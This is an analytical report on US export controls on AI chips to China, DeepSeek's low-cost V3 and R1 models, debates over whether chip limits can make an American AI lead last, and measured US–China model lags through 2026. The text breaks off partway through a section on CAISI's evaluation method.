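# Chip Export Controls and the Durability of the American Lead in AI

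## What the chip controls restrict and what an AI lead consists of

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export its most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, and for most of that time its policy has been to deny those licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, gives mainly military reasons. It wants to keep the chips out of Chinese weapons design, battlefield planning and surveillance.

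Many supporters of the controls hope for more than that. American companies make the most capable AI models, called frontier models, and Chinese companies follow some months behind. Supporters hope that a shortage of chips in China will widen that gap, or keep it from ever closing. Sceptics expect Chinese developers to get round the shortage with cleverer methods, copied models, smuggled or rented hardware and eventually chips of their own. Who is right depends a good deal on what chips contribute to AI and how fast a lead in AI shrinks on its own.

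### What AI chips do

A modern AI model is a huge collection of numbers, called parameters, and building or using the model consists almost entirely of multiplying grids of numbers. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the usual kind of AI chip, performs thousands of these multiplications at once, far more than an ordinary processor can. In AI, "compute" means the supply of this calculating power.

The best-known use of compute is training, in which thousands of chips run together for weeks or months, adjusting the model's parameters until it predicts its training material well. Running the finished model for users, called inference, takes far less compute per question but continues for as long as people use the model.

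Research also takes chips, because developers have to test ideas to find out which ones work. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes the routine at DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose January 2025 models set off much of the argument over the controls. The company's engineers try a technique on small models, tune it briefly at large scale, and only then include it in the one full training run. They tested a way of training with 8-bit numbers on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before relying on it. A developer with few chips can run fewer such trials, so scarcity may slow the discovery of methods as well as the building of models.

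Training depends mostly on calculating speed. Inference depends more on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch numbers from its memory, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The distinction is less clear for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. These models learn partly by generating many attempts and receiving a score for each, so slow inference also slows their training, as *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* points out.

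The links between chips matter too, since a frontier model is far too big for one chip. DeepSeek's V3 model divides its work among many sub-networks, or "experts", and its engineers consider a case in which each expert has its own chip. Every token (a word or piece of a word) must travel to nine experts and back in each of the model's 61 layers. Travel time alone would limit the model to about 67 tokens a second over links of 50 gigabytes per second (GB/s), and to around 1,200 over links of 900 GB/s. Both figures are theoretical best cases, but they explain why American officials took an interest in links.

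### Why a few governments can restrict the supply

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the AI chips in use. In August 2022 it estimated that the controls put $400 million a quarter in Chinese sales at immediate risk, Fortune (2023) reported. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, credit much of Nvidia's success to its software, which AMD and Intel have not matched. They also found that the best 2025 chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's at 16-bit arithmetic.

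Nvidia owns no chip factories. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes its processors, and needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML builds these machines. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the processor and come mainly from two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung. IFP notes that when these suppliers run at full capacity, making chips for China leaves fewer for everyone else.

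Under the foreign direct product rule, an advanced chip made abroad with American equipment needs an American licence, much as if it were exported from the United States. Restricting Dutch chipmaking machines requires Dutch cooperation, and the Dutch government has blocked exports of ASML's most advanced models to China. In principle, that should keep Chinese factories from making chips of the two- and three-nanometre generations, according to *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Limits on machines mainly affect China's own chip production, while the chip rules restrict its purchases.

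### What a lead is, and why it shrinks

America's lead in AI can mean different things. Some people mean better models. The natural measure is the lag, the number of months a follower takes to match what the leader's best model can already do. Others mean more compute, expressed as a ratio, so a compute ratio of 10 means the leader has ten times as much. Still others mean wider use, the share of the world's people and businesses that rely on American systems.

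A country can lead in compute, models or use without leading in the other two. For example, a company may release a second-best model with open weights, so that anyone can download and run it, and win more users than the maker of the best one. Chip controls directly restrict compute. They affect models indirectly, by preventing whatever improvements the missing compute would have made possible. They could strengthen or weaken the American lead in use, since customers who cannot buy American chips have a reason to look for another country's.

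A lead in models tends to be short because much of what goes into it reaches rivals. Developers publish their methods, and DeepSeek has released code for training and for communication between chips along with its papers. Even an unpublished method can help rivals once they have seen that it works. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 but withheld the details of its training. By May 2025, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* listed five models from other developers that used a similar strategy, three of them Chinese. Researchers also take know-how with them when they change employers, though how much this matters is hard to measure. Followers can also save work through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

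AI capability depends on efficiency as well as physical compute. As methods improve, the same capability takes less compute, and many more companies can build a model that only the richest could build before. For instance, one change in V3 lets the model predict an additional token at each step. The prediction is right 80 to 90 per cent of the time, so the model generates text 1.8 times as fast. Analysts multiply physical compute by the efficiency of the methods that use it and call the product effective compute.

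Some arithmetic helps here. Suppose that the effective compute of both sides grows tenfold a year, that the follower has a tenth of the leader's chips, that both use the same methods, and that capability depends on effective compute and nothing else. The follower then reaches the leader's present level in one year. In general the lag in years is

lag = log R / log g

where R is the compute ratio and g is the factor by which effective compute grows each year. A ratio of 100 would give a lag of two years, so doubling the lag means squaring the ratio. But a ratio that holds steady also holds the lag steady, because efficiency gains that both sides share lift both equally. The tenfold growth is an invented number and no real rivals share all their methods. Still, the formula shows that a follower can reproduce last year's best model cheaply, every year, and never catch up with this year's. Evidence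 of the first does not settle the second.

Britain restricted exports of textile machinery and know-how during the first industrial revolution, but rival industries in the United States and continental Europe got both anyway. Del Sozzo and colleagues call this the classic example of failing to hold a technology back for good, and they see little evidence, past or present, that a gap created by chip controls would last long. The comparison is imperfect, because an emigrant mechanic could carry the design of a spinning machine in his head and a local workshop could then build it, while a country that knows how an Nvidia chip works still needs the means to make millions of them.

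### The aim in officials' words

The clearest official statement of the controls' aim is *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), the prepared text of a speech from 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first rule. Sullivan, who advised President Biden, described the older policy as a "sliding scale" that required staying "only a couple of generations ahead", and he considered it out of date. For certain foundational technologies, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

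His examples of those technologies were advanced logic and memory chips. He set no target for AI models. People dispute the further claim that a lead in chips produces a lasting lead in models.

When it revised the controls a year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) described them as consistent with Sullivan's policy and denied that they were trade protection. It also answered critics, one of whom had objected that Washington would struggle to keep so large a lead if it acted alone and alienated its allies. Another argued that Chinese weapons mostly use older chips made in Chinese factories. The bureau granted that some weapons may, but held that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design new weapons need advanced chips.

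Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubles every 1.43 years, which makes them about eleven times as fast in five years. Under the sliding scale that Sullivan abandoned, officials would keep raising the limit on what China may buy. If they leave the limit where it is, the gap between permitted chips and the best chips widens every year without any new rule.

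### The rule of October 2022 and the H800

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, on 7 October 2022. The rule covered only chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more and also scored at least 4,800 on a measure of calculating speed that BIS later named total processing performance (TPP). Most applications to sell such chips to China faced a presumption of denial, meaning BIS would refuse them unless it saw a special reason to approve them.

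TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The formula in the 2023 version of the rule is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS counts trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, and the 2 reflects the convention that each step is two operations. Multiplying by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers both score 4,800. Where a chip offers several bit lengths, the highest score counts.

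The H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, met both conditions, so it could not be exported to China. Nvidia's specifications list 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes a shortcut that works only when half of the numbers are zeros, which the rule does not count. Without the shortcut, the H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second. Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length of 8 gives 15,832, more than three times the threshold. The chip's links run at 900 GB/s, which meets the other condition.

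Nvidia responded by slowing the links. The H800 is an H100 with links of 400 GB/s and weaker 64-bit arithmetic, which AI hardly uses. Its TPP was still 15,832, but the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence. Nvidia adapted an older chip, the A100, in the same way to make the A800.

Opinions differ on how much the slower links hurt. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, judged in *Wafer Wars* that the adapted chips performed nearly identically to the originals in real AI work, and put shipments to China in the hundreds of thousands. DeepSeek's engineers, who had to train V3 on H800s, call the cut in bandwidth significant. They arranged the model so that each token goes to at most four groups of eight chips, and at times they used as many as 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each chip to move data around.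 The slower links were a real burden, but the engineers overcame it largely through extra engineering work and built the model.

### The rule of October 2023

BIS changed the test after a year because it had concluded that chips just outside the rule could train AI models nearly as well as the ones inside it. It dropped the condition about links, so a TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself to bring a data-centre chip under the full licence requirement, which ended legal sales of the H800.

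| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No licence needed | Licence needed |

Buyers could get around a limit on speed per chip by joining up a larger number of small chips. To prevent this, BIS added a measure called performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 now needs a full licence if its density is 5.92 or more. Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) notes that 5.92 is just below the A100's density of 6.04. Half an A100 would have a TPP of 2,496, well below the 4,800 threshold, but the rule would still cover it because its density would be 6.04.

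The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University thinks officials probably wanted simply to lower the TPP threshold to 1,600. That would have restricted discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming chips too. Older chips need more silicon for the same speed, so a density test exempts many of them. Exporters have to notify BIS before sending an intermediate band of chips to China, and wait for its answer.

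The rule also extended the chip controls to 43 more countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, because BIS worried about diversion, the movement of legally exported chips to buyers barred from having them. It covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies too. However, a Chinese company could still rent restricted chips from a cloud provider. CSET noted this at the time and thought officials would probably address it in the coming year.

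A comparison by Del Sozzo and colleagues gives a rough measure of the difference between the two rules. They compared Nvidia's fastest chip of 2025, the B300, with the fastest chip that each set of thresholds would let the company export freely. The B300 is 3.54 times as fast as the chip allowed under the 2022 thresholds and 23.6 times as fast as the one allowed under the tighter set. They attribute the tighter set to a rule of January 2025, but it dates from October 2023.

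These ratios somewhat overstate the B300's practical advantage. The B300 reaches its highest TPP with 4-bit numbers, and as of December 2025 IFP knew of no frontier developer that trained large models in a way that benefited from them. With 8-bit numbers, both ratios fall by a third, to about 2.4 and 16. The ratios also compare single chips, and a buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them, if enough are available, though this takes more money and electricity.

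### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS kept adding to the rules. In December 2024, it restricted sales of HBM, which CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* describes as critical for AI. In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, better known as the AI Diffusion Rule.

The AI Diffusion Rule extended the chip controls from China and countries through which chips might reach it to the whole world. Eighteen close allies could keep buying chips with few limits. China and other countries under American arms embargoes stayed under the presumption of denial. BIS gave most of the remaining countries a quota of 790 million TPP each for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s at 15,832 TPP per chip. Approved companies had ways to exceed the quota. The rule also required licences to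 export the parameters of the most capable closed models, but not those of open-weight models.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of this. Two days earlier BIS, by then under President Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. BIS said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The quotas never took effect. The announcement made little difference for China, because the October 2023 thresholds did not depend on the AI Diffusion Rule. Those thresholds still determined which chips needed a licence even after BIS eased licensing for some of those chips in January 2026.

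## DeepSeek's models of January 2025 and the argument that chip limits can make a lead last

DeepSeek trained its best-known models on H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. The company, an offshoot of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released the language model V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, on 20 January 2025. Both models are open-weight and came close to the best American ones, reportedly for about $6 million. Many people concluded that the export controls had failed.

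### How DeepSeek built V3 and R1

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, because it sends each token to only a few of its experts. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek's engineers rated it about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stronger in mathematics and weaker on factual questions in English. They had also found a way to shrink the key-value cache, the memory a model keeps of a conversation. *DeepSeek Debates*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), puts the reduction at about 93 per cent.

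R1 came out of a second stage of training, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes in detail. In the purest version, R1-Zero, the model writes 16 answers to a question with a known solution, usually in mathematics or programming, and a program scores them. Each answer then gets an "advantage":

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If four of the 16 answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, the right ones get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. DeepSeek did not show R1-Zero how to reason, but the model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The run had 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, so the model wrote more than five million answers, which is work for chips that are good at inference.

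### What the $6 million paid for

V3's training took 2,788,000 GPU-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. The main run used 2,664,000 of them, and the rest went on teaching the model to handle longer texts and on final tuning. DeepSeek's engineers assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

DeepSeek said this figure left out earlier research and trial runs. It also left out salaries, data and the cost of buying the chips. R1's extra stage cost another $294,000, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

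The figure for V3 is believable because it is consistent with what was already known about how much compute training takes. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates that V3 needed about 2.5 million GPU-hours, using standard formulas that relate the size of a model and its training data to the compute required. The estimate relies on DeepSeek's own figure for the amount of training text, which outsiders cannot verify.

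People misleadingly compared $5.6 million, the cost of one successful training run, with the billions that American companies spend on everything they do. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. They believed that the company and High-Flyer shared around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips: about 10,000 H100s, about 10,000 H800s, and the rest mostly H20s, slower chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the October 2023 rule. DeepSeek had not confirmed any of this. Others misreported the total as 50,000 H100s or 50,000 H800s, either of which would have been a far more powerful fleet.

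### Why it looked like failure

On Monday 27 January 2025 Nvidia's share price fell 17 per cent, wiping close to $600 billion off the company's value. NBC DFW called it the biggest drop ever for an American company. Fortune (2025) reported that Broadcom, another chip designer, fell by an even larger percentage.

According to CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, investors and policy analysts had believed that America led partly because its companies could afford enormous numbers of Nvidia's best chips. The controls were meant to protect that advantage, but a Chinese company had nearly caught up using 2,048 weakened chips. It also charged about 4 per cent of what OpenAI charged for o1, according to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), though some analysts suspected it made little or no profit at that price. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik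 moment".

People who said the controls had failed often meant either that they had not held China back or that large numbers of advanced chips were no longer necessary. Gregory Allen of CSIS told a House committee that the first claim had some merit and the second was wrong. Leaky controls on valuable chips call for a different response from tight controls on useless ones, and Nvidia's share price could not show which Washington had.

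### Amodei's argument

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in late January 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, argued that DeepSeek's success made the controls more important. His argument has six premises.

1. Capability rises with compute. In his invented example, each tenfold increase in spending on training lets a model solve another fifth of important coding tasks.
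2. Methods and hardware improve, so the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of perhaps 4 a year.
3. Developers spend the savings on stronger models and do not cut their budgets.
4. AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost all things will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. It will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.
5. Only well-enforced export controls can stop China from getting millions of chips.
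6. Without those chips China will lack such AI, at least for a time. Because AI can help to build better AI, the United States and its allies might then turn a temporary lead into a durable one.

Amodei called the final step a possibility and wrote that it was unclear whether a world where only one side had such AI would last.

Amodei had argued for tighter controls before R1's release. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, an opinion article from 6 January, he and Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, urged the incoming administration to establish a "historic advantage" (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025). They expected AI to be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering by 2027, and thought that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, was struggling to meet demand even at home.

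### The eightfold saving

Amodei needed to show that V3 was an ordinary product of the second premise. If costs fall fourfold a year, a model trained 9 to 12 months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet should cost a third to a quarter as much for the same quality. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet, by an amount that would halve the cost of training it. So

4 (a year of progress) × 2 (lower quality) = 8

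and V3 could have cost an eighth as much as the American models of a year earlier without beating the trend. Eight times $5.6 million is about $45 million. Amodei would reveal only that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's", which is consistent with that.

Both factors are open to doubt. The factor of 4 a year is a guess. Amodei's team had estimated 1.68 a year in 2020, for better algorithms alone, and he thought that progress had sped up since. The RAND commentary gives him some support. In it, Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim report that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year, and that hardware doubles its performance per dollar every two years, a factor of 1.4. Together these make about 4. But V3 ran on chips of a 2022 design, so newer hardware can explain little of its low cost. Without the hardware factor, the trend would give a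 saving of about 5.7 times, and V3 would be on trend only if Sonnet had cost no more than about $32 million.

Amodei's factor of 2 for V3's lower quality is a competitor's opinion. If V3 was as good as Sonnet, as DeepSeek's own tests suggest, his trend explains only a fourfold saving. In that case, if Sonnet cost more than $22 million to train, V3 was cheaper than the trend predicts.

DeepSeek looks better in a comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. That model took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, eleven times as many as V3, and performed no better, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). Most of the difference arises because Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, eleven times V3's 37 billion. DeepSeek chose a design that needed less computation than Meta's and executed it very well. It may have beaten the trend by a factor of two or so, but not by the factor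 of several hundred that people implied when they compared $6 million with billions.

### How well the other premises hold

The first premise is well supported for the kind of training that produced V3, because formulas drawn from earlier models closely predict V3's compute. R1 fits the premise less well, because a training stage costing $294,000 was enough to bring DeepSeek roughly level with o1 about four months after OpenAI released it. Amodei explained this by saying that reasoning models were at a "crossover point", where spending was still so low that small sums produced large gains and several companies could keep up. He expected this period to end soon, but until it does, a large advantage in chips gives only a small advantage in reasoning.

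Good evidence for the third premise appeared after the essay. Janet Egan's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) cites an estimate that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 6.4 × 10²⁶ operations to train. That is around 200 times the compute used to train V3, which came out seven months earlier. Cheaper methods did not lead American companies to buy fewer chips. Egan's report comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and had funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also supports work on the risks of AI.

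Egan also reports that the compute used to train notable models doubles about every five and a half months, or grows by a factor of 4.5 a year. Combined with the 2.8 from better algorithms, this means effective compute at the frontier grows about thirteenfold a year, which can be used as *g* in the formula lag = log R / log g. Amodei thought that the biggest American companies had two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek, which implies a lag of three to five months. A two-year lag would require a ratio of about 170. The formula assumes that both sides use the same methods, but it gives a rough idea of how severe the chip shortage would have to be.

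The fourth premise is the least supported. Amodei gives no derivation for "millions of chips", and the second premise weakens it. Suppose the AI he describes takes two million chips to build in 2027. If costs fall fourfold a year, it takes 500,000 in 2028 and 125,000 in 2029, and a company with 50,000 chips of the 2027 kind could build it after about two years and eight months. Efficiency gains therefore limit how long a chip shortage can hold a company back, even if the shortage never eases.

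On the fifth premise, Amodei argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. He also expected Chinese chips to remain well behind. But many chips were going to China legally. Patel and colleagues estimated that Nvidia had made more than a million H20s in nine months. An H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's calculating speed, so a million of them equal about 150,000 H100s for training, though they do much better at inference. China could therefore already buy AI chips by the million, but whether that mattered depended on the type of chip and its use. Amodei wanted the H20 banned, so his premise applies to stricter controls than those then in force.

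He was more definite about the sixth premise a week or so later, in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China. He said that a gap of more than two years "isn't feasible" and that America should aim for two. He wanted to use perhaps six months of that lead to make AI systems safe, which he thought impossible if China was level with America and neither side dared to slow down. He also hoped to negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Even a two-year lead would require stopping China from stealing the best models, and he called that "quite challenging".

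So by Amodei's own account, chips alone do not make the lead durable. They provide a couple of years, and something done in those years has to make the lead last. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, doubts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that there is any such lead to exploit. He argues that AI capabilities spread within months, as software does, so a country that gives up safety rules for speed gains nothing lasting. His argument is strong against leads that consist of know-how, but weaker against leads that rest on a rival's shortage of chips, because a country that obtains a model still needs chips to run it for millions of users.

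### Whether scarcity taught efficiency

Brookings, a Washington think tank whose donors include Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, published the opposite reading on 29 January. *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that "scarcity fosters innovation", because companies with unlimited chips feel little pressure to use them well, while Chinese engineers had no choice. It also argues that China will one day make leading chips of its own and will then have both the hardware and the better methods. It therefore recommends that the United States try to stay ahead through investment and light regulation instead of holding China back. Jack Corrigan of CSET similarly told GZERO Media that American efforts to hobble Chinese AI had created a need for more efficient methods.

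Amodei answered that DeepSeek had not been very short of chips. He argued that if it had 50,000 Hoppers, it was within a factor of two or three of the major American companies, and that the controls were not the main reason for its inventiveness. His comparison overstates DeepSeek's training capacity, though. If 30,000 of those chips were H20s, all 50,000 together could train only about as fast as 24,500 H100s. Amodei's example of an American rival, xAI's Colossus cluster, had by his estimate two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek, so its training capacity would have been roughly four to six times as large.

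DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, did feel a shortage of chips. He said that money had never been the difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Supporters of the controls often quote this, along with his remark that Chinese companies needed four times the computing power to get the same results. But he attributed the fourfold difference to less efficient training methods and data, each of which doubled the compute required. That remark is evidence of a gap in skill at the time, which DeepSeek then did a good deal to close.

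The shortage clearly produced one of the new methods. DeepSeek's engineers devised an elaborate scheme for moving data between H800s because Nvidia had slowed the links to satisfy the 2022 rule, and the scheme mostly made up for the slower links. The smaller key-value cache saves money however many chips a company has, and companies with plenty of chips were finding savings too. Patel and colleagues point out that Google had released a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1 and at a lower price. In the 15 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the price of using a model fell about tenfold while quality rose.

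Lin and Heim add that if a lack of compute improved innovation, poorly funded start-ups would lead the field. This is a little unfair to Brookings, which claimed only that scarcity makes engineers efficient. Their better argument is that scarcity also limits how many experiments engineers can run. DeepSeek is a poor example of what engineers can achieve without chips, because it had one of the largest collections of chips in China to experiment with.

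But if DeepSeek had nearly enough chips, as Amodei argued, the controls had not yet limited it much, and its success is not evidence that they work or that they fail. Amodei still counted the case as a success for the controls, because DeepSeek would otherwise have had a full fleet of H100s. He also took its mixture of chips as a sign that officials were closing the loopholes. However, the H800s calculated as fast as H100s, and about 10,000 of the chips seem to have been H100s, which no one could legally send to China.

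### Why controls act late

Supporters of the controls explained DeepSeek's chips better, arguing that the controls had hardly started. Heim and Huang, writing in the same week as Amodei, dated the real restrictions to October 2023. Lennart Heim also co-wrote the RAND commentary, and Egan thanks him for comments on her report, so these analyses are less independent than their different institutions would suggest.

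A rule takes time to have an effect for several reasons. Officials may get it wrong at first. According to Lin and Heim, the Commerce Department noticed the flaw that permitted the H800 less than a month after issuing the October 2022 rule, but took most of another year to correct it. Buyers also stock up when they see a rule coming. Reports of a ban on high-bandwidth memory appeared in July 2024, and Chinese companies stockpiled the memory before the ban arrived in December. And chips already installed keep working. High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before they were controlled, and DeepSeek could still learn from experiments on them years later.

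Companies feel the shortage most when they have to expand. Heim and Huang wrote that in early 2025 Chinese companies were running data centres with tens of thousands of chips bought before the restrictions, while American companies were building data centres for hundreds of thousands. If the next generation of models needed 100,000 chips for training, the controls would matter a great deal.

Lin and Heim believe that banning the H800 promptly would have made V3 much harder to build, because DeepSeek would have had to use H20s, which have 6.7 times less computing performance than the H100. V3's main run took about 54 days, and on the same number of H20s it would have taken about a year if calculating speed was the only limit. To finish in 54 days, DeepSeek would have needed some 13,700 H20s, and Nvidia was making over a million. The ban would have raised the cost of V3 considerably, but it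 would not have stopped DeepSeek from building it.

Heim and Huang distinguish two effects of better methods. The "access effect" lets small developers reach a capability that only rich ones had before, as DeepSeek did with V3. The "performance effect" lets developers with large clusters go further than anyone has yet gone. Heim and Huang did not expect the controls to stop individual models from being developed. The controls are aimed at the performance effect and at wide use of AI, since companies spend 60 to 80 per cent of their compute on serving models to users. By this account, the controls delay competitors but do not stop capabilities from spreading.

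Egan hopes the United States can gain more than time. She describes a cycle in which a country with more compute trains better models, runs more of them, and uses them to generate training data and test ideas for the next generation. If that cycle is strong enough, the follower's lag grows each year even when the ratio of chips stays constant, which is impossible under the simple formula. But she does not trust export controls to secure such a lead. She warns that the American lead "may be short-lived", because restrictions can push allies towards other suppliers, and she wants the government to promote American data centres abroad as well. Her evidence for the cycle is mainly a description of how developers work, and she does not measure how much a lead contributes to its own growth.

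Supporters of chip controls can blame any disappointing result on delay unless they specify when the delay will end. By December 2026, more than three years had passed since the October 2023 rule, and Chinese developers had been through at least one full round of new models. Supporters can no longer say that the rule is new, though they can still point to gaps that officials left open.

### The forecasts in December 2026

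Amodei's forecast of AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things has until the end of 2027 to come true. In some fields it now looks much less extravagant. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. But AI is still a long way from "almost all things". The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI systems complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2, compared with 2.5 per cent for the best system of October 2025. The forecast about Nobel Prize winners, which has a similar deadline, also remains open.

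Amodei was right that American companies would soon match DeepSeek's costs, and Google arguably already had. He also expected the gap in chips to grow greatly with the next generation of clusters, and the evidence suggests that it has. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee, a ratio of about 1 to 14. This estimate compares single sites, whereas Amodei was comparing companies.

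He predicted that the period in which several companies could make good reasoning models would end rapidly as spending rose. That prediction has done badly, because spending rose and almost two years later DeepSeek is still making them, as are other Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Zhipu. How far behind they are depends on the measure used, and a larger gap in chips may not have produced a larger gap in models.

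Nobody can yet judge the forecast that matters most for the controls, which is whether only America and its allies will have very powerful AI or China will have it too. Amodei said the outcome would depend on strict enforcement and on a ban that included the H20 chip. In January 2026, the US government instead eased licensing for some of the restricted chips.

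## The distance between American and Chinese models from 2023 to 2026

American companies have made every model at the frontier of AI since 2023, and Chinese companies have taken an average of seven months to match them. Epoch AI calculated that average from data through December 2025. Estimates from 2026 range from a few weeks to a year, sometimes because they are based on tests of different models, but mostly because they are based on different definitions of being behind.

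### The seven-month average

AI developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A single benchmark soon stops being useful for comparison, because models improve until they all score close to 100 per cent. Epoch therefore combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

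Epoch measures the lag on a given day by taking the best Chinese model available and finding the last day on which the best American model scored no higher. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. By this measure, the lag has ranged from 4 to 14 months since 2023. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier. The shortest lag is about the time between the releases of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1.

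The measured lag depends heavily on the date of measurement, because it grows by a day every day between Chinese releases and can drop by months when a strong Chinese model appears. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was then more than eight months old. Four weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly above o3.

### Open-weight models in early 2026

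Epoch AI later found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. The best open-weight models in that period came from Chinese companies, so this figure approximates China's lag.

That apparent rapid catching up may partly reflect a change in Epoch's rule for deciding when one model has matched another. To allow for the margin of error in ECI scores, Epoch recalculated the index many times, each time from a random sample of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. A model could therefore count as level even if it scored lower in most of them. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months.

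The gap in capability suggests an even longer lag. Open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 points, about as much as OpenAI gained in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model at the end of the period, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months old when K2.6 came out. OpenAI's best model that week scored nearly 8 points higher than K2.6.

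Epoch AI found a lag of 3 months and a gap of 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025. Those figures include American open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, so the slight increase since then does not mean that Chinese developers fell further behind.

Epoch thinks the four-month figure may be too low, for two reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. American companies also do not always release their most capable models, and Epoch can score only models that enough people have tested.

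### Two months or eight for DeepSeek V4 Pro

Some good evidence supports the suspicion about public benchmarks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing office, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026). By DeepSeek's own figures, it was roughly level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were only about two months old.

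CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations, where a strong pupil and an easy question both make a right answer more likely. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

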